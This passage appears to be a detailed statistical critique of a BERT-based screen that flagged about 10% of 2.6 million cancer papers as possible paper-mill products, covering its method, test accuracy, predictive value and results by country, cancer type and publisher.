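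With two classes, the new layer has only 1,536 weights (2 × 768), and all the other weights start from their pre-trained values, so fine-tuning can work with a few thousand papers and takes little computing. Devlin and colleagues pre-trained this size of BERT for four days on 16 specialised chips, but could fine-tune it for any of their test tasks within a few hours on one graphics processor.

### From sentence scores to a flag

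BERT can process at most 512 tokens at once, and the usual software cuts off anything beyond that. The computation needed to relate every token to every other also grows with the square of the text's length. To avoid losing the ends of long abstracts, Scancar and colleagues split each title and abstract into sentences and ran BERT on one sentence at a time.

Probably only a small minority of abstracts exceeded the original BERT's 512-token limit. According to González-Márquez and colleagues, 512 tokens correspond to roughly 300 to 400 words, and about 98% of the abstracts they mapped were shorter. They used a version of BERT with a biomedical vocabulary. The original BERT splits technical terms into more pieces, so somewhat more abstracts would exceed its limit.

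Splitting the text into sentences had larger effects on the training. It increased the number of examples to some 25,000, from 3,082 training papers with about eight sentences each. But nobody had labelled the individual sentences, so each took the label of its paper. A sentence saying that lung cancer is a leading cause of death would count as "paper mill" in one abstract and "genuine" in another. If it occurred equally often in both classes, the model would learn to give it a probability near 0.5. Sentences typical of only one class would get probabilities closer to 0 or 1.

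Splitting the text into sentences also removes any clue that depends on comparing them. Mill papers often lack coherence between sections, but a model that processes each sentence separately cannot detect a conclusion that contradicts the results.

To score a paper, the team averaged the probabilities of its sentences, including the title:

P = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Here n is the number of sentences and pᵢ is the probability for sentence i. The model flags the paper if P reaches a chosen threshold.

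The following title and seven-sentence abstract are invented, as are the gene ABCX9 and all the probabilities.

| Invented text | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| Title: Silencing ABCX9 inhibits the growth and invasion of gastric cancer cells | 0.93 |
| Gastric cancer is one of the most common malignancies worldwide. | 0.62 |
| The role of ABCX9 in gastric cancer remains unclear. | 0.90 |
| We measured ABCX9 in 60 pairs of tumour and normal tissue. | 0.71 |
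| High levels were associated with poor survival. | 0.78 |
| Knockdown of ABCX9 suppressed proliferation, migration and invasion. | 0.95 |
| One of the three cell lines did not respond, and we could not explain why. | 0.12 |
| ABCX9 may be a novel therapeutic target in gastric cancer. | 0.91 |

The probabilities add up to 5.92, so the average over the eight sentences is 0.74. The model would flag this paper with a threshold of 0.7 but not with one of 0.8. Without the unusual sentence about the cell line that did not respond, the average would be 0.83. But a single sentence out of eight can change the average by at most 0.125, so a paper needs suspicious wording in much of its abstract to get a high score.

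An average of 0.74 does not mean that the paper has a 74% chance of coming from a mill. The model learned from a collection in which half the papers were cases, surely a far higher share than in the real literature, and averaging sentence probabilities does not give a probability for the whole paper. Scancar and colleagues suggest that later work could calibrate the scores, adjusting them so that, for example, about 70% of the papers scored at 0.7 are cases.

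The team chose its threshold to favour specificity. A higher threshold falsely flags fewer genuine papers but misses more mill products. Favouring specificity seems right for a screen of millions of papers, most of them presumably genuine. The article does not give the threshold's value, so readers cannot tell how close to it a typical flagged paper scored.

The team also tried combining BERT's sentence probabilities using logistic regression, a standard statistical model that can give different weights to different sentence positions. A plain average ignores sentence order, but a stock phrase might be more telling in the last sentence than in the first. The regression did no better than the average, so the team dropped it.

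### Choosing the model and its settings

Scancar and colleagues compared BERT with five related models. RoBERTa is similar to BERT but uses a revised training procedure. BioBERT is BERT with extra training on biomedical papers, while PubMedBERT was trained on such papers from the start and has a biomedical vocabulary. Longformer and Clinical Longformer accept much longer texts. The team wanted to know whether biomedical training or longer input would help. They chose the original BERT because it performed well and required relatively little computation, and they reported the details of the comparison in a supplement.

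The cancer screen used a model trained on books and Wikipedia, but a bigger or more specialised model would probably have improved the results only a little. When González-Márquez and colleagues compared eight versions of BERT without fine-tuning them, PubMedBERT was the best at grouping papers by subject. Fine-tuning, however, seems to remove most of the advantage of specialised training. In experiments by Bless and colleagues, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa both reached an F1 score of 0.905 for paper-mill articles, where 1 is perfect. SciBERT, which was trained on scientific text, reached 0.911, and the best of the seven models reached 0.926.

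The team then ran 150 tuning trials, each time training the model with a different combination of settings that the training itself cannot adjust. These are usually the learning rate (how far each correction moves the parameters), the batch size (how many examples the program processes before each correction) and the number of passes through the training data. Devlin and colleagues recommended three learning rates, two batch sizes and two to four passes, or 18 combinations, so 150 trials is a fairly thorough search.

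Such searches can also reveal trade-offs. Zhou (2026) reports that, for BERT-type models that sort medical papers by study type, giving some classes extra weight during training raised sensitivity but generally worsened the other measures.

Scancar and colleagues report results for the single model their search produced. In training, the new layer starts from random values and the examples arrive in random order. A second run with identical settings would therefore flag a slightly different set of papers. Bless and colleagues trained each of their models five times and averaged the results. The *BMJ* article gives no measure of how much the flags would vary between runs.

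The team ran the final model over the whole cancer corpus, including the 3,853 papers from the training and optimisation sets. Even if the model flagged all 1,926 cases among them, these would make up only 0.7% of the 261,245 flags.

### What the model responds to

The team gave the model titles and abstracts, after stripping out formatting that might identify a journal. It did not give the model author names, affiliations, journal names or citation counts. The model also did not receive the full text, so it had no access to the figures, and it could not check gene sequences.

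What the model learned from the text is much less clear, because it is spread across 110 million parameters, none of which represents a rule that a person could read. Scancar and colleagues say they cannot directly identify the features that BERT uses. They could list the most common phrases in the cases' titles and check which kinds of paper the model misclassified. But a phrase can be common among the cases without influencing the score.

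A flagged paper may share a mill's template or show traces of some other misconduct. It may also be honest work whose wording a mill copied, or the work of honest researchers who imitated published papers without knowing that a mill had written them. Or the model may be wrong. The score does not distinguish between these cases, so only someone who examines the paper can tell which one applies.

To find differences that a person can measure, Bless and colleagues compared retracted papers of all kinds with their matched controls and counted how often each text repeated itself. Different nouns made up 57% of all nouns in the retracted papers and 68% in the controls. Part of that gap could come from differences in length, because longer texts repeat more words. Within single sentences, the gap narrowed to three percentage points (92% against 95%).

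This suggests that repetition contributes little to the cancer detector, which never processes more than one sentence at a time. Stock phrases are more likely to help it. Bless and colleagues found that retracted papers overused certain expressions, such as "developed rapidly" in computer science. They also built a simpler detector based only on which words occur in a text, not their order. It reached an F1 score of 0.854 for paper-mill articles, not far below BERT's 0.905, so word choice alone provides much of the signal. Some of those words may merely reflect the topic. A model that has learned to associate microRNAs with paper mills will also give a genuine microRNA paper a higher score.

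### Why the team withheld the model

Scancar and colleagues did not release the fine-tuned model or its code, because people could use them to evade detection. A paper mill with a copy could score each sentence of a manuscript and rewrite the highest-scoring ones until the average fell below the threshold. In the invented example, replacing the title that scored 0.93 with one that scored 0.5 would lower the average from 0.74 to 0.69, just below the threshold of 0.7. The team also did not publish the list of flagged papers, but the corresponding author will supply it on reasonable request.

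Bless and colleagues, by contrast, published their code, data and trained models. They recognised the same risk, but argued that "security through obscurity is rarely an effective strategy in the long term". The cancer team's openness about its method partly supports that argument. BERT, PubMed and the Retraction Watch database are all freely available, and the team describes in the *BMJ* article how it chose its cases and controls. A competent programmer could build a rough copy of the detector and use it to find wording that would often get past the original.

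Secrecy still makes evasion harder, since a mill could not be sure that its copy would classify a given manuscript the same way as the original. But it also limits honest researchers, who can request the list of flagged papers and check a sample by hand but cannot run the model on genuine papers they choose or see how changing one sentence affects the score. They could build a copy to test, but any fault they found might not exist in the original.

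## Test accuracy and what it implies for the flagged papers

Outsiders cannot run the model, so its published test results are the best evidence of how often its flags are right. Scancar and colleagues tested it on two sets of labelled papers, then ran it on 873 unlabelled papers with known errors.

### Results on labelled papers

| Test | Paper-mill papers flagged | Presumed genuine papers left unflagged | Accuracy |
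|---|---|---|---|
| Internal (cases from Retraction Watch) | 239 of 276 (87%) | 263 of 275 (96%) | 91% |
| External (cases from sleuths' lists) | 2,698 of 3,094 (87%) | 3,073 of 3,100 (99%) | 93% |

In the internal test, the model correctly classified 502 of 551 papers, cases and controls together, which is an accuracy of 91%. QUT wrongly said in its announcement that the model "correctly identified suspicious papers 91 per cent of the time". The model identified 87% of the paper-mill papers. QUT also called the test papers "verified examples", although the team had only assumed that the labels were correct.

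Accuracy is a poor summary of a screening tool's performance because it depends on the mix of papers. Half the test papers were cases, so the 91% accuracy is roughly the average of the rates for the two groups, 87% and 96%. In a literature where 10% of papers came from mills, a program that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate.

The external test adds information about sensitivity because sleuths chose its cases mostly for manipulated images, which are not part of the model's input. Springer Nature published more of these papers than any other publisher, and their number peaks in 2019 and 2020, two or three years before the Retraction Watch cases peak. Sensitivity was 87% in both tests, so the model probably does more than recognise the papers that Wiley retracted from Hindawi's journals.

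*Detecting Fraud-Associated Characteristics in the Medical AI Literature* describes another detector, built from 2,478 papers on medical AI and labelled using Retraction Watch data. Given one retracted paper and one other paper, it would rank the retracted one as more suspicious about 92% of the time. But it relied most on general features, such as the variety of the vocabulary and the number of references, rather than on specific signs of fraud. According to the abstract, this was because of the large share of Hindawi papers among the retractions.

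In the cancer study, the sleuths' cases still resemble the training cases in their topics and in the large share from Chinese institutions. The 87% figure therefore applies to mill papers similar to those used in training. The screen could miss papers much more often if they came from a mill that worked on other topics or that nobody had caught.

Across both tests, the model missed 433 of 3,370 paper-mill papers. Papers from 2014 made up 12% of the misses but only 3% of all test papers, so the model missed at least a fifth of that year's mill papers. The figures for 2015 were 13% and 5%. Because the training cases peak in 2022, the model had fewer examples of the older templates. Epidemiology papers were also slightly overrepresented among the misses. First authors in China wrote 90% of the missed papers, a figure the team uses to answer concerns about bias.

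### Papers with wrong sequences or cell lines

The 873 additional papers came from three earlier studies of errors in cancer research. The team removed any that were already in its training or test sets.

| Papers | Flagged |
|---|---|
| 193 with cell lines that could not be verified | 130 (67%) |
| 567 from the list by Park and colleagues | 425 (75%) |
| 113 from *Molecular Cancer* and *Oncogene* | 75 (66%) |
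| All 873 | 630 (72%) |

Scancar and colleagues expected the model to flag most of these papers but not all, since honest laboratories also make such errors. The 72% does not measure sensitivity, because nobody knows how many of the papers came from mills.

This rate is still more than seven times the rate in the whole cancer corpus. The model could not check gene sequences or cell lines, so the overlap between its flags and these errors is independent evidence that it flags unreliable papers.

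There is no comparison group. Papers with wrong sequences are mostly laboratory studies of human genes, and so are many of the retracted papers used for training, so the model might also be likely to flag a sound paper on the same kind of gene. Running the model on a few hundred gene papers with correct sequences could have shown how much of the 72% comes from the topic alone.

### Weaknesses in the labels and controls

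Some labels in both tests may be wrong. The "Paper Mill" tag is only as reliable as the publisher's investigation, and the sleuths' lists are based mainly on manipulated images, which also occur in papers that no mill produced. Mislabelled cases could make the measured sensitivity too high or too low. An undetected mill paper among the controls would count as a false positive if the model flagged it, making the model look worse than it is.

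The choice of controls is a bigger problem. The team measured specificity only on Nordic, Taiwanese and elite-journal papers, and the external test left out the Taiwanese ones. Neither test included ordinary papers by, say, Indian or Japanese researchers in mid-ranking journals. Both tests also left out routine gene studies by honest doctors at Chinese hospitals, which are probably the genuine papers most similar to the paper-mill cases.

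The model's specificity was lower in the internal test, where it wrongly flagged 12 of 275 controls (4.4%), than in the external test, where it wrongly flagged 27 of 3,100 (0.9%). One would expect the opposite, because the internal controls came from the same collection as the training papers.

The Taiwanese papers may explain the internal test's higher false-positive rate. They made up 27% of the internal collection, so the 275 test controls should have included about 75 of them, along with about 13 papers from Chinese institutions. If the other 187 controls had the external test's false-positive rate, they would account for one or two of the 12 false positives. That would leave about ten among the 88 papers from Taiwan and China, a rate of around 12%. This is a guess from very small numbers, and the *BMJ* article does not break down the 12 by origin, but it gives reason to doubt that the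 1% rate holds for genuine papers from every country.

### Estimating how many flags are right

The positive predictive value depends on sensitivity (*s*), specificity (*c*) and prevalence (π). *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the standard formula:

PPV = sπ / [sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)]

Scancar and colleagues estimate that about 70% of the flagged papers come from mills and the rest are genuine. This estimate assumes that 10% of all papers come from mills.

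However, a prevalence of 10% doesn't quite fit the result of the screen. The denominator (0.087 + 0.036) is also the share of papers that the model should flag if the internal test's results hold. That share is 12.3%, but the model flagged 9.87%. If the sensitivity is right, the prevalence is below 10% or the specificity is above 0.96.

It is possible to estimate the prevalence from the flagged share instead of assuming it. Epidemiologists do this when they survey a population with an imperfect test, using a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the same relationship. The flagged share *f* consists of correctly flagged mill papers and wrongly flagged genuine ones:

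f = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)

Solving for π gives:

π = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Scancar and colleagues do not make this correction. Applying it to their figures, with *f* = 0.0987 and the internal test's specificity of 0.96, gives (0.0987 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.87 + 0.96 − 1), or 0.071. The table also shows the results for the external test's specificity and for a hypothetical lower value, all with a sensitivity of 0.87.

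| Specificity | Estimated prevalence | Flags that are right | Flags that are wrong | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (external test) | 10% | 237,000 | 24,000 | 91% |
| 0.96 (internal test) | 7% | 163,000 | 98,000 | 62% |
| 0.92 (hypothetical) | 2% | 54,000 | 207,000 | 21% |

A difference of three percentage points between the two measured specificities therefore changes the estimated number of wrongly flagged papers by about 75,000. Genuine papers greatly outnumber mill papers, so even a small error rate among them produces many wrong flags. Using the exact test counts instead of rounded rates changes the positive predictive values slightly, from 62% and 91% to 59% and 92%.

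An error in the sensitivity would change the estimated prevalence of mill papers but barely affect how far the flags can be trusted, which depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate. Suppose the model catches only half of the mill papers in the wider literature, because the undetected ones differ from those that journals have retracted. The estimated prevalence then rises from 7% to 13% if the specificity is 0.96, and from 10% to 18% if it is 0.99. The positive predictive value rises only from 62% to 65% in the first case and from 91% to 92% in the second.

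### Why the published interval is too narrow

Scancar and colleagues give the flagged share as 9.87%, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.83% to 9.90%. They calculated the interval by bootstrapping. They drew 1,000 random sets of papers from the corpus, allowing repeats within each set, and took the interval from the spread of the flagged shares.

The interval covers only sampling error, which is how much the share would vary by chance if the corpus contained a different selection of similar papers. With 2.6 million papers, that variation is tiny. If the model wrongly flags 4% of genuine papers, it will do so in every such selection, and the interval will be just as narrow.

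The team did not compute uncertainty intervals for sensitivity or specificity, saying it had measured them on fixed validation sets. That reason is unconvincing, because a fixed set of 275 controls is still a small sample of genuine papers. One more false positive among them would raise the estimated number of wrongly flagged papers in the corpus by more than 9,000.

Statisticians who study disease surveys have dealt with the same problem. As Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) point out in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, which deals with COVID-19 surveys, researchers estimate a test's sensitivity and specificity from data and so never know them with certainty. Rogan and Gladen provided a formula that allows for this uncertainty, which Edwards and colleagues reproduce:

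variance of π = [f(1 − f)/n + s(1 − s)π²/m + c(1 − c)(1 − π)²/r] / (s + c − 1)²

Here *n* is the number of screened papers, *m* the number of test cases and *r* the number of test controls. Each of the three terms in the square brackets shrinks as the corresponding group grows.

For the internal test, the exact counts give a prevalence of 6.7% and a standard error (the square root of the variance) of 1.4 percentage points. The 95% interval is about 3.9% to 9.5%, roughly 80 times as wide as the published interval for the flagged share. Almost 99% of the variance comes from the 275 controls and only about 0.025% from the 2.6 million screened papers, so narrowing the interval would take more controls, not more screened papers.

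Edwards and colleagues give a starker medical example, an East African study in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, but the standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. The specificity figure came from a study with only 32 uninfected people.

The external test had far more controls, and its interval for the prevalence is much narrower, from about 10.1% to 10.8%, with no overlap with the internal test's interval. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the difference, which fits the idea that the two sets of controls contain different kinds of paper. Choosing the narrower interval would be a mistake, because it is precise only about Nordic and elite-journal papers. Edwards and colleagues stress that the correction is valid only if the test's sensitivity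 and specificity also hold in the population under study. The variance formula doesn't account for the error that arises if they don't.

### Whether false positives could explain the total

A model that wrongly flagged 9% of genuine papers would flag about 238,000 papers in a corpus of this size, even if paper mills had written none of them. The screen flagged 261,245, which is close enough that a sceptic might argue all the flags were errors.

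The model wrongly flagged 12 of the 275 internal controls (about 4%) and 27 of the 3,100 external ones (about 1%). Both rates are below the 9.87% needed for false positives to explain every flag. At that rate, the model would have wrongly flagged about 27 internal controls and 306 external ones.

The advertised 91% accuracy implies a 9% error rate, but that rate includes missed mill papers, which made up 37 of the 49 errors in the internal test. It therefore doesn't measure how many flags are wrong. Scancar and colleagues acknowledge that about 30% of the flags may be wrong, based on their estimated predictive value of 0.7.

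The screen's own results also limit how high the false-positive rate can be in a group of papers, because false positives cannot outnumber flags. The model flagged around 1% of papers from the early 2000s. If mills wrote few or none of those papers, the model wrongly flagged at most about 1% of the genuine ones. The same reasoning applies to papers with first authors in the United States, 2% of which were flagged over the whole period.

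These ceilings rule out a uniform false-positive rate of 9%, or even 4%. With a flagged share of 1% and a specificity of 0.96, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives an impossible prevalence of −3.6%. Edwards and colleagues explain that this can happen when a test performs differently in the population than it did when its accuracy was measured. The model's specificity must have been higher for papers from the early 2000s than it was in the internal test.

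The model could wrongly flag a larger share of honest papers in recent years. The retracted papers used for training date from 2007 onwards, and studies of microRNAs became common only after the early 2000s. An honest microRNA paper from 2020 could therefore resemble the training papers much more easily than an honest paper from 2001. The upper limit on the false-positive rate for the early period doesn't apply to later years, when the model raised most of its flags.

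The false-positive rate could still be low for American papers and for old ones, but high for recent gene studies from countries where the model flags many papers. The tests included too few genuine papers of that kind to rule this out. The rate in those groups would have to be very high to explain the entire total, and the 873 papers with known errors suggest that many flags there are justified. But a rate well above 4% would make the 62% in the table too optimistic.

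### Interpreting a single flag

Even a correct overall predictive value would not apply equally to every flagged paper. If the specificity were 0.99 everywhere, about half of the flags would be right in a group where the model flags 2% of papers, as it does for the United States, compared with about 96% in a group where it flags 20%. The gap would be smaller if genuine papers in the second group also resemble the retracted ones more closely, which seems likely.

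An editor can also use these figures to judge a single manuscript. Dividing the sensitivity by the false-positive rate gives the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds that a paper comes from a mill. The factor is about 22 with a specificity of 0.96 and 87 with a specificity of 0.99. If one in 50 of a journal's submissions comes from a mill (odds of 1 to 49), a flag would raise the probability to about 31% with the lower factor or 64% with the higher one. Either probability would justify a closer look at the manuscript but not a rejection.

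Further evidence can again raise the odds that a flagged paper came from a paper mill if it is independent of the paper's wording, such as a gene sequence that doesn't match the gene in the title. A topic such as a microRNA in lung cancer isn't good additional evidence, because the topic probably already influenced the model's result.

A flagged paper that researchers fabricated without a mill's help counts as a false positive in these calculations, although readers should not rely on it. The share of flagged papers that are unreliable may therefore be higher than the share that come from mills.

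News coverage has not always made these distinctions. A photo caption in Mathur (2026), *AI analysis shows fake studies may be flooding cancer research worldwide*, said that nearly one in ten cancer papers had been "flagged as fake". The text beneath more accurately described the papers as potentially linked to paper mills.

Checking flagged papers by hand would establish their reliability better than further calculation. Experts could take 100 at random and look for wrong sequences, reused images and impossible data. A sample of that size would give the share of genuine papers to within about ten percentage points, enough to tell a predictive value of 62% from one of 91%. The experts would also need to check unflagged papers on the same topics, without knowing which papers had been flagged. Scancar and colleagues acknowledge that they did only limited checking by hand, and they suggest verifying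 a larger and more varied set of Chinese papers in future work. A well-made fake may contain no visible fault, however, and the experts would then have to ask its authors for the original data.

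## What the screen of 2.6 million papers found, January 2026

Scancar and colleagues sorted the 261,245 flagged papers by year, country, cancer type, research area, publisher and journal rank. One paper can count in several rows of this table.

| Group | Flagged papers | All cancer papers | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus, 1999–2024 | 261,245 | 2,647,471 | 10% |
| One year in the early 2020s | 26,457 | 171,656 | 15% |
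| Top tenth of journals, 2022 | 3,383 | 28,991 | 12% |
| China | 177,907 | 497,672 | 36% |
| Iran | 6,801 | 33,935 | 20% |
| Saudi Arabia | 1,607 | 10,308 | 16% |
| Egypt | 2,229 | 14,618 | 15% |
| Pakistan | 883 | 6,578 | 13% |
| Malaysia | 870 | 6,615 | 13% |
| Gastric cancer | 18,398 | 82,690 | 22% |
| Bone cancer | 8,458 | 39,433 | 21% |
| Liver cancer | 26,730 | 136,719 | 20% |

Chance explains very little of the variation between these groups. Even for Pakistan, the smallest group, the margin of sampling error is under one percentage point. A bigger worry is that the model may wrongly flag genuine papers more often in some groups than in others.

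### Growth from 1999 to 2022

The model flagged about 1% of cancer papers from the early 2000s and more than 15% of those from the early 2020s. The yearly number of flagged papers peaked in 2022 and fell slightly in 2023 and 2024, possibly because mills changed their templates or because PubMed had not yet listed every recent paper.

QUT put the peak at "over 16 per cent in 2022", while the *BMJ* article gives a figure of 15%. The article's figure comes from a single year's counts (26,457 of 171,656 papers, or 15.4%), but the article does not name the year. Both figures can be right if that year was 2021 or 2023. This is more likely, because the article uses the 15% to describe how far the share had risen by the early 2020s and does not call it the peak. If the year was 2022, QUT's figure is wrong. The difference is small either way, since flagging 16% of the 171,656 papers would add only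 about 1,000 flags.

Nearly all the growth in flagged papers came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the year the flags peaked. These dates don't fit with a Future Campus news item, *Paper Mills Blight Cancer Research*, which linked the steep rise to the arrival of easily available language models.

From 1999 to 2022 the yearly number of flags roughly followed an exponential curve, which accounts for 92% of the variation between years (R² = 0.92). Some of this growth reflects the growth of cancer research, but the flagged share also rose about fifteenfold in some twenty years, doubling about every five years. If the number of cancer papers tripled over the same period, the number of flags would have doubled about every three and a half years. That is still much slower than the 1.5-year doubling time that Richardson and colleagues calculated for suspected mill papers in all fields.

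False positives could explain part of the difference. If the model wrongly flagged close to 1% of genuine papers every year, nearly all the flags from the early 2000s would be errors. The true number of mill papers would then have started near zero and grown more steeply than the number of flags.

The 1% share for the early 2000s could also be too low. Most of the retracted papers used for training appeared between 2013 and 2023. The model did poorly even on the test papers from 2014 and 2015, and it may do worse on papers from 2005. Nobody has checked the older literature thoroughly, so it may contain mill papers that no journal has retracted. Scancar and colleagues acknowledge that these gaps could exaggerate the rise. The figures for recent years are better supported, and the low early share is weak evidence that mills were nearly absent then.

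### Countries

Each paper counts only towards the country of its first author's institution. A paper with a first author in Wuhan and five other authors in Boston counts as Chinese, while one by a Chinese scientist employed in Boston counts as American. If a paper comes from a mill, the mill may operate in a different country from the one where the first author works.

Authors at Chinese institutions wrote 19% of the papers in the corpus but 68% of the flagged ones. The model flagged 83,338 of the about 2.15 million papers from outside China, or 3.9%. The United States had the second-highest number of flagged papers, 10,511, but these were 2% of its cancer papers. Future Campus reported 764 flagged papers from Australia.

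The published ranking covers only the 25 countries with the most flagged papers, so a country with a small research output could have a higher share of its papers flagged than Iran and still not appear.

These figures show that papers from Chinese institutions resemble retracted mill papers far more often than papers from elsewhere do. Earlier retractions were also concentrated in China. In 2022 Byrne and colleagues collected 204 retracted papers whose notices mentioned a mill, an undisclosed third party or a sale. All 204 came from China, and 186 had authors at Chinese hospitals. But 151 of the 204 belonged to mass retractions, so the known mill papers come largely from a small number of investigations. Templates sold mainly to customers in other countries may be rare among the retracted papers. If so, the model would miss many papers based on those templates, and the shares for other countries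 would be too low. Critics have also argued that the Chinese share is too high because the model is biased.

China's growing output probably explains part of the rise in the flagged share. If the model had always flagged 36% of Chinese papers and 4% of the rest, growth in China's share of cancer papers from 5% to 30% would have raised the overall flagged share from 5.6% to 13.6%. The actual flagged share started lower, at about 1%, so it must also have risen within at least one of the two groups. Scancar and colleagues do not give the yearly figures for each country that would show how much each cause contributed.

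### Research areas

An AI tool used the papers' titles, abstracts and PubMed subject headings to assign them research areas and cancer types. A paper could be assigned to several areas. The share of papers flagged was above 10% in cancer biology and other fundamental research, in the development or evaluation of treatments, and in diagnosis and prognosis. It was below 2% in epidemiology, in survivorship and supportive care, and in health policy.

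This pattern fits the view that mills prefer laboratory studies, which they can invent without recruiting patients. It also closely matches the training data, where the most common fields among the retracted papers were cancer biology and cancer therapy, followed by diagnosis. The model could easily miss the work of a mill that specialised in surveys of cancer survivors, because the training data would include few or no examples of it.

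The map of biomedical abstracts by González-Márquez and colleagues, made without training a detector, gives some support. Retractions reached 4.2% in its region for cancer drugs, marker genes and microRNAs. Both results show that the mill papers caught so far are mostly laboratory studies, but they are much weaker evidence that epidemiology and policy research are nearly free of mill papers.

### Why gastric, bone and liver cancer rank highest

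The screen flagged between 10% and 15% of papers on most cancer types. The share was well above that range for gastric, bone and liver cancer, and lowest for breast, skin, prostate and blood cancers. QUT also listed lung cancer among the types with especially high rates, whereas the *BMJ* article highlights it for having the most flagged papers, 28,435.

Scancar and colleagues offer three explanations for the high shares in gastric and liver cancer. The simplest is that both diseases are common in China, so Chinese researchers study them more. If the model flagged 36% of Chinese papers and 3.9% of all others regardless of the cancer, Chinese institutions would need to have produced roughly 58% of gastric cancer papers to explain the 22% flagged. For liver cancer, the figure would be about 49%. Both are far above China's 19% share of the whole corpus, but not implausible for diseases so common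 there. The article has no breakdown of cancer types by country to test this.

Disease burden is a less obvious explanation for bone cancer, where Chinese institutions would need to have produced about 55% of the papers. Scancar and colleagues do not discuss bone cancer separately.

Their next explanation involves misidentified cell lines, which are unusually common in research on gastric and liver cancer. Souren, Fusenig and colleagues (2022), in *Cell line authentication*, reviewed 747 manuscripts that the *International Journal of Cancer* considered between July 2018 and June 2021. The journal requires authors to document the identity of every human cell line they use, preferably with a DNA profile. At least 216 of the 4,138 human cell lines in the manuscripts (5.2%) were misidentified, including 25.4% of gastric cancer lines and 16% of liver cancer lines. Scancar and colleagues misreport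 the gastric and liver figures as shares of all misidentified lines.

Six cell lines supposedly from the stomach or liver accounted for 76 of the 216 cases. They include BGC-823 and SGC-7901, sold as gastric cancer, and BEL-7402, sold as liver cancer. Five of the six are HeLa, a fast-growing line established in 1951 from a patient's cervical cancer, and the other is a hybrid of HeLa and an unknown cell. Chinese researchers established all six, and as far as Souren and colleagues know, only Chinese groups use them in manuscripts.

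Scancar and colleagues suggest that mills may be exploiting a weakness in these fields by choosing popular topics where such errors already go unnoticed. The errors themselves have a more innocent explanation. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Investigation of Cross-Contamination and Misidentification of 278 Widely Used Tumor Cell Lines*, tested cell lines from 28 institutes in China and found that 128 of the 278 (46%) were misidentified or contaminated, including 52 of the 71 lines established in China. Laboratories did have these cells, so many researchers who published results on SGC-7901 presumably did the experiments, but on the wrong cancer. According to Souren and colleagues, several Chinese cell banks and companies sell lines contaminated with HeLa, sometimes with misleading test reports.

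Souren and colleagues followed up 63 manuscripts with serious cell-line problems that their journal had rejected. The journal had told the authors what was wrong, but other journals later published 45 of the manuscripts with the data from the misidentified lines still included. In five cases the authors had renamed a misidentified line. The editors also received paper-mill manuscripts with fabricated or recycled test reports, but do not say how many.

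A gastric cancer paper shows how hard it is to tell the causes apart. *Retraction* (2025), a notice in *PLOS ONE*, concerns a study of drug resistance that used the SGC-7901 cell line and three drug-resistant lines derived from it. The journal found repeated regions within several images, and the authors did not supply the original data or respond to the concerns about the cell line. The paper is clearly unreliable, but these facts don't show whether a mill produced it.

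The link between cell lines and flags is also indirect. Souren and colleagues say that authors rarely name their cell lines in titles, abstracts or keywords, so the names can have had little effect on the model, which received only titles and abstracts. The flags and the cell-line errors are better seen as separate signs of problems in the same fields.

The remaining explanation is inertia. A mill with a working template for gastric cancer can keep changing the gene, and it has little reason to start again with another disease. This fits the "theme and variations" model, and unlike the other two explanations, it could apply equally well to bone cancer. Scancar and colleagues did not test it, but they could do so by grouping the flagged papers on each cancer by shared phrasing. If a few old templates account for the high shares, the groups should be large and persist for many years.

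### Publishers with the highest shares and the highest counts

| Publisher | Flagged papers | Its cancer papers | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verduci Editore | 2,834 | 4,199 | 67% |
| International Scientific Literature | 1,261 | 2,776 | 45% |
| E-Century | 4,620 | 10,510 | 44% |
| Spandidos | 19,043 | 49,796 | 38% |
| Ivyspring | 3,065 | 10,069 | 30% |
| IOS Press | 3,079 | 10,302 | 30% |
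| Springer Nature | 40,293 | Not stated | About 10% |
| Elsevier | 39,753 | Not stated | About 10% |
| Wiley | 28,330 | Not stated | About 10% |

The ranking by share covers only the 25 publishers with the most flagged papers. The figures for Verduci come from a single journal, the *European Review for Medical and Pharmacological Sciences*, and those for International Scientific Literature also come from one, *Medical Science Monitor*.

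The four publishers with the highest shares of their own papers flagged are small and account for only 11% of all flagged papers. Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley together account for 41%. The shares flagged at these three are close to the average for the whole corpus, and their flagged papers are spread over more than 500 journals. Wiley's count probably includes papers from Hindawi, many of which Wiley has already retracted.

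A large number of Chinese authors cannot fully explain the high flagged shares of the top four publishers. On average, 36% of papers with a Chinese first author were flagged, but the share was 67% for Verduci's journal and above 36% for the other three publishers. Their journals must therefore attract papers that resemble the retracted ones more closely than the average Chinese paper does, perhaps because they publish many gene studies.

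Other sources also point to problems at these publishers. Park and colleagues found wrong gene sequences in roughly a tenth of each year's papers in *Oncology Reports*, a Spandidos journal. Scancar and colleagues report that earlier studies had found problematic papers at publishers with high shares of flagged papers, and that the Chinese government had criticised some of these publishers for a lack of academic rigour. None of this shows that any publisher cooperated with a mill. Mills reportedly return to journals that have accepted their manuscripts, so a single journal with weak editorial checks could receive many of them.

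### Journals in the top tenth

Scancar and colleagues also ranked the journals by impact factor, roughly the average number of citations a journal's recent papers receive. In the top tenth of journals, the share of papers flagged rose from a low level in the early 2000s to 11.7% in 2022 (3,383 of 28,991). That is about three quarters of the share for all journals in the early 2020s, so a high impact factor is only a modest safeguard.

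The true share of mill papers in these journals could be even higher. About 38% of the controls came from *Cell* and three other highly cited journals, and the team chose the Taiwanese controls for their citations. Training on these papers should have made the model less likely to flag papers in leading journals, because it would associate their style with genuine research. Checks of gene sequences, which do not depend on style, had already found many errors in *Molecular Cancer*, another highly cited journal.

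The flagged share rose across the whole literature, including the top tenth of journals. Scancar and colleagues conclude that mills have become more ambitious and now target journals with higher impact factors. Mills have a motive to do so, because they can charge more for a place in such a journal. But the share in the top tenth would have risen even if mills had never changed their targets. A faster rise there than in other journals would be evidence of a change, but Scancar and colleagues do not report that comparison.

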